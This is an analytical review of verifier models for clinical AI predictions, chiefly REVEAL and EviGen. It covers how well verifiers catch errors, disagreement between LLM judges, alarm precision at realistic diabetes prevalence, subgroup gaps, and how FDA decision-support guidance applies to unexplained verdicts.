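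A model can still catch some of its own errors if the verification step has an advantage that the first attempt lacked. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several. The verifier may compare multiple attempts and use their disagreements to find what to check, concentrate on one claim at a time, or look up evidence that the first attempt missed. The coded checks give CausalOdyssey's verifier some of these advantages, which may be why its verdicts are informative even though the same model does the reasoning and the verifying. REVEAL's verifier has fewer. It scores each path separately, so it can't compare an argument for diabetes with one against it, and it doesn't look up evidence.

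### Small verifiers and strong reasoners

*Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 verifiers on answers from 15 models and found that errors from stronger models are harder to catch. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other surface errors, which verifiers can easily reject. Stronger models make fewer errors of this kind. Verifiers also approve nearly all of the strongest models' right answers. A hospital that installs a better reasoner but keeps its small verifier may still have fewer errors overall, but the verifier will catch a smaller share of them. Med-TIV's gains also shrink with stronger reasoners, which fits this pattern.

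*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) provides evidence on how much better the second model needs to be. It compares two ways of spotting wrong answers without any training labels. One uses the answering model's own uncertainty, and the other uses a second model's probabilities as it reads the answer. In seven pairings of models from different families, the result depended on how much more accurate the second model was at the task itself. The table gives AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones, using whichever of two second-model measures did better:

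| Second model's lead in accuracy | Pairings | Answering model's own uncertainty | Second model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 57 points | 4 | 71–77% | 81–88% |
| 1 to 8 points | 3 | 82–85% | 70–75% |

A second model that was only slightly better than the first did worse than a measure of the first model's own uncertainty. REVEAL's verifier starts from a weaker position than any of these. Before training, Llama 3.2 1B predicted diabetes for only 11 of the 356 patients who developed it at the private hospital, and for none of the 147 in MIMIC-IV, so nearly everything useful that it adds must come from the outcome labels. Given the uncertainty result, Chaturvedi and colleagues could also compare the verifier's scores with the reasoner's own probability of answering "true" or "false", which would take little extra work.

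Larger reviewers also miss many errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested six setups in which one model reviewed another's work, on tasks that included computer code. Depending on the setup, the reviewer found 35 to 58 percent of factual errors and 9 to 31 percent of errors that depended on the context in which the work would be used. An explanation that cites a high glucose result but overlooks steroid use contains a similar error of context.

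### Natural errors in explanations

A step verifier is meant to find errors in the explanation, rather than the wrong predictions, diagnoses and answers discussed so far. Most of the evidence that it can comes from errors introduced on purpose. For example, EviGen's verifier preferred a sound explanation to a corrupted copy in 98.8 percent of pairs. Li and colleagues also tested it on explanations that nobody had corrupted.

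In one study, researchers had Llama 3.1 70B write ten explanations for each of 300 patients from their task of predicting death within a year. The verifier scored all ten, and the researchers ranked them from best to worst. An LLM judge then decided whether each explanation's reasoning followed from the evidence it quoted.

| Verifier's rank | Share that passed the judge |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56.7% |
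| 2 | 60.3% |
| 3 | 56.7% |
| 4 | 50.7% |
| 5 | 52.0% |
| 6 | 54.7% |
| 7 | 54.3% |
| 8 | 53.0% |
| 9 | 49.0% |
| 10 | 42.3% |

Explanations ranked last were clearly worse, passing 42.3 percent of the time compared with 54.1 percent for the other nine ranks combined (95 percent confidence interval for the difference, 5.7 to 17.6 points). Rank was much less informative among those nine. Seventh-ranked explanations passed more often than fourth-ranked ones, and second-ranked explanations did better than first-ranked ones.

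A hospital that showed doctors only the top-ranked explanation would gain little, because that explanation would pass 56.7 percent of the time, compared with 53.0 percent for one picked at random. Across all pairs of one passing and one failing explanation, the passing one ranked higher only about 54 percent of the time, calculated from the table with ties counted as half. This figure somewhat understates the verifier's ability, because for some patients all ten explanations may have passed or all ten failed, leaving no passes and failures for a ranking to separate.

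The gap between 98.8 percent and these results has at least two causes. Each corrupted copy contained three or more inserted errors, while a natural explanation may contain only a single subtle one. The verifier was also trained on errors that GPT-4o-mini generated, which may not resemble the mistakes that Llama makes. Li and colleagues call the verifier a "preliminary screening tool", and this experiment supports little more than using it to discard the worst of ten explanations.

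### When the judges disagree

The EviGen experiment treats an LLM judge's decision as the truth, which is risky in clinical text. *Confidence Is Not Probability* (2026) compares two LLM judges with physicians on summaries that four open models wrote from MIMIC-IV records. Codex-GPT-5 labeled 93.4 percent of the summaries problematic, while Phi-4, a smaller model that had also written some of them, labeled 10.5 percent problematic. Two board-certified physicians reviewed 200 summaries and labeled 59.5 percent problematic.

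Cohen's kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.009 to 0.151, little better than chance. Much of this disagreement may be about how serious an error must be before a summary counts as problematic, rather than about which errors the judges noticed. If one judge rejects 93.4 percent of summaries and another rejects 10.5 percent, they can agree on at most 17.1 percent, even if the strict judge rejects every summary that the lenient one does. Chance alone would produce 15.7 percent agreement, so kappa can't rise above about 0.02. The physicians' ratings also suggest that judges' standards matter, since each physician found only one summary in 200 fully trustworthy.

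The choice of judge also changes how good a verifier appears. ClinTrust, a tool built for the same study, uses 26 automatic checks, including whether the numbers match the record, to predict whether a summary is reliable. Its AUC was 84.6 percent when Codex-GPT-5 supplied the labels and 69.5 percent when the physicians did. Unlike kappa, AUC doesn't depend on the tool's cutoff, so a stricter cutoff can't explain the whole drop. Even against the physicians' labels, ClinTrust outperformed the writing model's word probabilities, which had an AUC of 58.3 percent.

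REVEAL's outcome labels avoid this problem because a recorded diagnosis doesn't depend on which judge reads the explanation. However, a test of the explanations would face it.

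## Is a one-word verdict enough for use in patient care?

Whether one word is enough depends on who or what uses it. In REVEAL, only the software that chooses among the ten reasoning paths uses the verdict, and the doctor doesn't need to see the scores. A hospital could also use the score to hold back doubtful predictions until a person has read the notes, or show the verdict to the doctor as a warning next to the prediction.

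Software can rank ten reasoning paths from numbers alone, so written reasons would add nothing. A reviewer who will read the notes anyway mostly needs to know which patients to start with. But if the reasoner predicts diabetes and the verifier outputs "incorrect", a doctor has to decide which model to believe, and one word gives no grounds for believing either.

### REVEAL's alarms in an ordinary population

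A hospital first needs to know how often a high-risk label would be right among its own patients. On the private test set, 66.8 percent of REVEAL's high-risk labels were right, but half of those patients went on to develop diabetes. If $\pi$ is the share of people who develop the disease, $r_1$ the recall for them and $r_0$ the recall for everyone else, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r_1\,\pi}{r_1\,\pi + (1-r_0)(1-\pi)}.$$

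The table applies the private hospital's recalls to 1,000 people, of whom 116 develop diabetes, to match the US prevalence of 11.6 percent that Chaturvedi and colleagues cite. For HiTGNN, the table uses the recalls that agree with the bootstrap results.

| | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoner, single answer | 63 | 53 | 353 | 15% |
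| REVEAL | 71 | 45 | 268 | 21% |
| Direct classifier | 92 | 24 | 474 | 16% |
| HiTGNN | 89 | 27 | 367 | 19% |

Only about one in five REVEAL alarms would be right. The verifier still helps, since the reasoner alone would find eight fewer cases and raise 85 more false alarms. An alarm from REVEAL roughly doubles the odds that a person will develop diabetes, which may justify a cheap blood test but not much more. With the MIMIC-IV recalls, only 14 percent of alarms would be right, barely more than the 11.6 percent expected from picking at random.

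These figures are only illustrative, because prevalence counts people who already have diabetes. The relevant figure for screening is the share of undiagnosed people who will develop it within a given period, which is usually much lower. In the private hospital's collection, after all filters, 1,717 patients had a later diagnosis and 106,222 did not, a rate of 1.6 percent. At that rate, REVEAL would find about ten cases per 1,000 people and raise about 299 false alarms, so only 3 percent of its alarms would be right. The true percentage could be higher, because the test set's non-diabetic patients resemble the diabetic ones in age, race and gender, which probably makes them harder to distinguish from diabetic patients than the hospital's other patients would be.

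### Why the score needs correcting too

Prevalence also changes the meaning of a verifier score. REVEAL's training collections were about half diabetic, like its test sets. Suppose a verifier is well calibrated for such a population and gives a score of $s$ to a path that predicts diabetes. If the notes of diabetic and non-diabetic patients look the same elsewhere and only the proportions differ, the corrected score $s'$ satisfies

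$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

With $\pi$ at 11.6 percent, a score of 0.7 becomes 0.23. A doctor who saw the original score would reasonably read it as a 70 percent chance of diabetes, which is about three times too high. The original score would have to exceed 0.88 for diabetes to be more likely than not.

This error also affects a verifier whose scores nobody sees. If the paths that predict diabetes for a patient score 0.7 and the others score 0.3, the correction changes these scores to 0.23 and 0.77, reversing their order. A score alone can be enough to choose among paths, but a hospital would have to adjust it using its own patients' outcomes.

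### Holding back doubtful predictions

In the REVEAL row of the table, 313 of the 1,000 predictions are wrong, counting both missed cases and false alarms. If a further check held back 60 percent of the wrong predictions and 20 percent of the right ones, someone would have to read the notes of 325 patients, 137 of whom had a correct prediction. Doctors would receive the other 675 predictions without review, and 125 of those would be wrong. The error rate among released predictions would fall from 31 to 19 percent.

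REVEAL's verifier could not easily provide this check, because the system has already used its scores to choose the prediction. It rated the winning paths highest, so many of the remaining errors are predictions to which it gave high scores. A hospital could still use some information in the scores that the vote leaves out, by holding back a prediction when all ten paths score poorly or when two paths with opposite predictions both score well. Neither rule requires the verifier to give reasons.

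The reviewer doesn't need to see the verdict either, and might judge more independently without it. A hospital could also add some randomly chosen predictions to the queue. The reviewer's decisions on those would show how many errors the verifier lets through, which the hospital couldn't learn from the held-back cases alone. This check matters because a verifier's approval can be weak evidence, as it was in CausalOdyssey.

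### What readers have made of explanations and warnings

EviGen's warnings are more specific than a verdict on the whole analysis. In its published example, the message "Possible hallucination - Check whether this information exists in the evidence" appears next to the flagged step, so the doctor knows which claim is doubtful and what to do about it.

No one knows whether such flags help doctors. Li and colleagues say they have not run a controlled study of whether flags improve the quality or speed of human review. In their pilot, seven medical students each read three kinds of output for the same 20 patients, in random order: EviGen's explanation with its flags, an ordinary language model's explanation, and the predictor's evidence and scores with no explanation. The students then rated their agreement with 30 statements about each kind, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

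| | Statements | EviGen | Ordinary explanation | Evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 14 | 3.85 | 4.13 | 2.60 |
| Informativeness | 3 | 3.29 | 2.86 | 3.10 |
| Actionability | 6 | 3.76 | 3.19 | 2.74 |
| Trust | 6 | 3.12 | 3.10 | 2.95 |
| Engagement | 1 | 3.43 | 3.43 | 2.14 |
| Average of the five categories | | 3.49 | 3.34 | 2.71 |
| Average of all statements | 30 | 3.62 | 3.59 | 2.73 |

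The published averages, 3.49 for EviGen and 3.34 for the ordinary explanation, give the single statement about engagement as much weight as the 14 about usability. If every statement counts equally, as in the last row, EviGen's lead shrinks from 0.15 to 0.03. Six of the seven students still chose EviGen as their favorite. The students rated it well above the ordinary explanation for supporting a decision without dictating it (4.43 against 3.43), but found it more complicated.

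The pilot can't show what the flags contributed, because EviGen's output also had quotations, note IDs and attribution scores that the ordinary explanation lacked. The trust ratings are also hard to interpret. A useful warning should lower readers' trust in faulty explanations but not in sound ones, and the students couldn't reliably tell the two apart without the patients' records.

Li and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which a reader trusts a fluent, well-cited explanation that is wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes two kinds of error that this bias causes. People may follow incorrect advice, or they may fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. A verifier could make both more common. A doctor might treat a verdict of "correct" as a second opinion supporting a false alarm, or as a reason not to order a test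 when the model predicts low risk.

The endocrinologist who read REVEAL's explanations never changed a judgment, and Chaturvedi and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations are not unduly persuasive. But this was one senior specialist, who had assessed each patient before seeing the explanation. A general practitioner who sees the prediction first, during a ten-minute visit, may be easier to sway.

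A trial could test whether a one-word verdict is enough by randomly assigning doctors to see predictions with no verdict, a one-word verdict, a flagged step or a written critique. Researchers would count how often doctors rejected the wrong predictions and how often they kept the right ones. They would need both counts, because a warning that made doctors suspicious of every prediction would look good if they measured only the first.

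### Do the errors fall evenly across groups?

A doctor who reads an explanation can sometimes see that the reasoner used the patient's race. REVEAL's analysis of the Black woman with high blood pressure lists her ethnicity among the reasons for her high risk, as did the endocrinologist. A doctor who sees only the word "correct" can't tell whether race was used, so it matters whether the system treats groups differently.

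Chaturvedi and colleagues compared each group with all other patients in the same test set. They measured the difference in how often REVEAL gave a high-risk label, and the difference in recall for patients who developed diabetes. The table shows the private hospital's results in percentage points:

| Group, compared with all others | High-risk labels | Recall for diabetes | False alarm rate (calculated) |
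|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +3 | +6 | 0 |
| Hispanic patients | −5 | 0 | −10 |
| Black patients | +10 | +8 | +12 |
| White patients | −9 | −9 | −9 |
| Race unknown | −6 | −2 | −10 |

The last column is calculated from the other two and is not in the paper. Matching gave each group about as many patients with diabetes as without, so the gap in high-risk labels is the average of the gap in recall and the gap in false alarms. Rounding could shift the column's figures by a point or two.

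At this hospital, REVEAL finds a larger share of the Black patients who develop diabetes than of the White patients who do, but it also raises more false alarms about Black patients who don't. On MIMIC-IV, by contrast, recall was 6 points lower for Black patients than for others, 15 points higher for Hispanic patients and 10 points lower for women than for men.

Many of these gaps could be due to chance, because the groups are small. Only 356 patients in the private test set developed diabetes, so the standard error of a group's recall gap is at least about 5 points, and it is smallest when the group contains half of those patients. None of the private hospital's recall gaps is twice that size. The 12-point gap in false alarms for Black patients is harder to attribute to chance, because they are the largest racial group there and the standard error is again about 5 points.

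MIMIC-IV has only 147 test patients who developed diabetes, so the standard error is 8 points or more. If 15 of them were Hispanic, one patient would change that group's recall by nearly 7 points. The private collection has no Asian patients.

The verifier doesn't seem to have caused the gap in labels for Black patients, but it didn't remove the gap either. At the private hospital, the reasoner alone gave Black patients high-risk labels 9 points more often than others, and the gap fell to 1 point when demographics were left out of the prompt. Leaving them out is not a dependable remedy, however. On MIMIC-IV, the reasoner's recall was 3 points lower for Black patients than for others with demographics in the prompt, and 23 points lower without them.

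An explanation may also omit race even when race affected the prediction, so reading explanations isn't enough to detect its influence. A hospital could change only the recorded race in a sample of cases, run both models again, and count how many predictions and scores change.

### What US rules say about reviewing the basis of a recommendation

The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law passed in 2016, exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyze medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it. And it must let that professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

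The FDA explained how it interprets these criteria in nonbinding guidance issued on January 29, 2026. If doctors can't review the basis for the software's recommendations, the software counts as a device, so the developer may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it.

REVEAL should meet the first two criteria because it reads clinical notes. Its single prediction was a clearer problem under FDA's 2022 guidance, which treated software that gave a risk score for a specific disease as a device, according to National Law Review. FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. One of its examples is software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The exception doesn't cover predictions for the next 24 hours, because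 the doctor would have too little time to review them. A forecast of diabetes months or years ahead looks more like the cardiovascular example.

REVEAL's status would then depend largely on whether a doctor can review the basis of its prediction. FDA recommends that developers identify the information the software uses and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. Doctors should be able to tell whether the data represent their patients, and whether the software performs poorly or remains untested in some groups. The output should also flag a patient's missing or unexpected data. REVEAL has no feature for this, and its reasoner treated a missing family history as a sign of low risk in the man with the BMI of 55.7.

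The FDA example closest to an unexplained verdict is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and its labeling describes its purpose, users and outputs. FDA still classifies it as a device because doctors can't tell which information from the patient's record it considers, whether the developers tested it on independent data, or which key variables influenced its recommendations.

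The guidance doesn't discuss verifier models, so applying it to them requires inference. If a hospital's software showed only "incorrect" beside a prediction, the doctor wouldn't know what in the notes had led to that verdict. This is the same fault as in the mammogram example, and the software would probably count as a device. Having a clinician make the final decision, as Chaturvedi and colleagues intend, wouldn't change that if the clinician couldn't examine the basis for the verdict.

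The answer is less clear when the verifier only chooses among paths. Its developer could argue that the reasoner's explanation lists the patient's risk factors, which a doctor can check against the notes and weigh independently. FDA allows other approaches if they make independent review possible. But the agency also says doctors should be able to understand "how the logic was applied for the patient", and in REVEAL part of that logic is a ranking by a model that gives no reasons. The same doubt applies to predictions that pass a hold-back filter, because no one reviews them before they reach the doctor.

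EviGen comes closer to what FDA describes, because its quotations and attribution scores connect the explanation to the prediction. But the agency also advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the most relevant information first and making the rest available when needed. Students in the EviGen pilot rated it less usable than the ordinary explanation, giving it 70.0 versus 83.6 on a standard 0-to-100 usability scale.

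A hospital could follow this advice by showing a short warning that the doctor can open to see the doubtful claim and the passage from the notes that contradicts it. REVEAL's verifier could supply only the warning, so the claim and the passage would have to come from a step verifier or from a system that searches the record.
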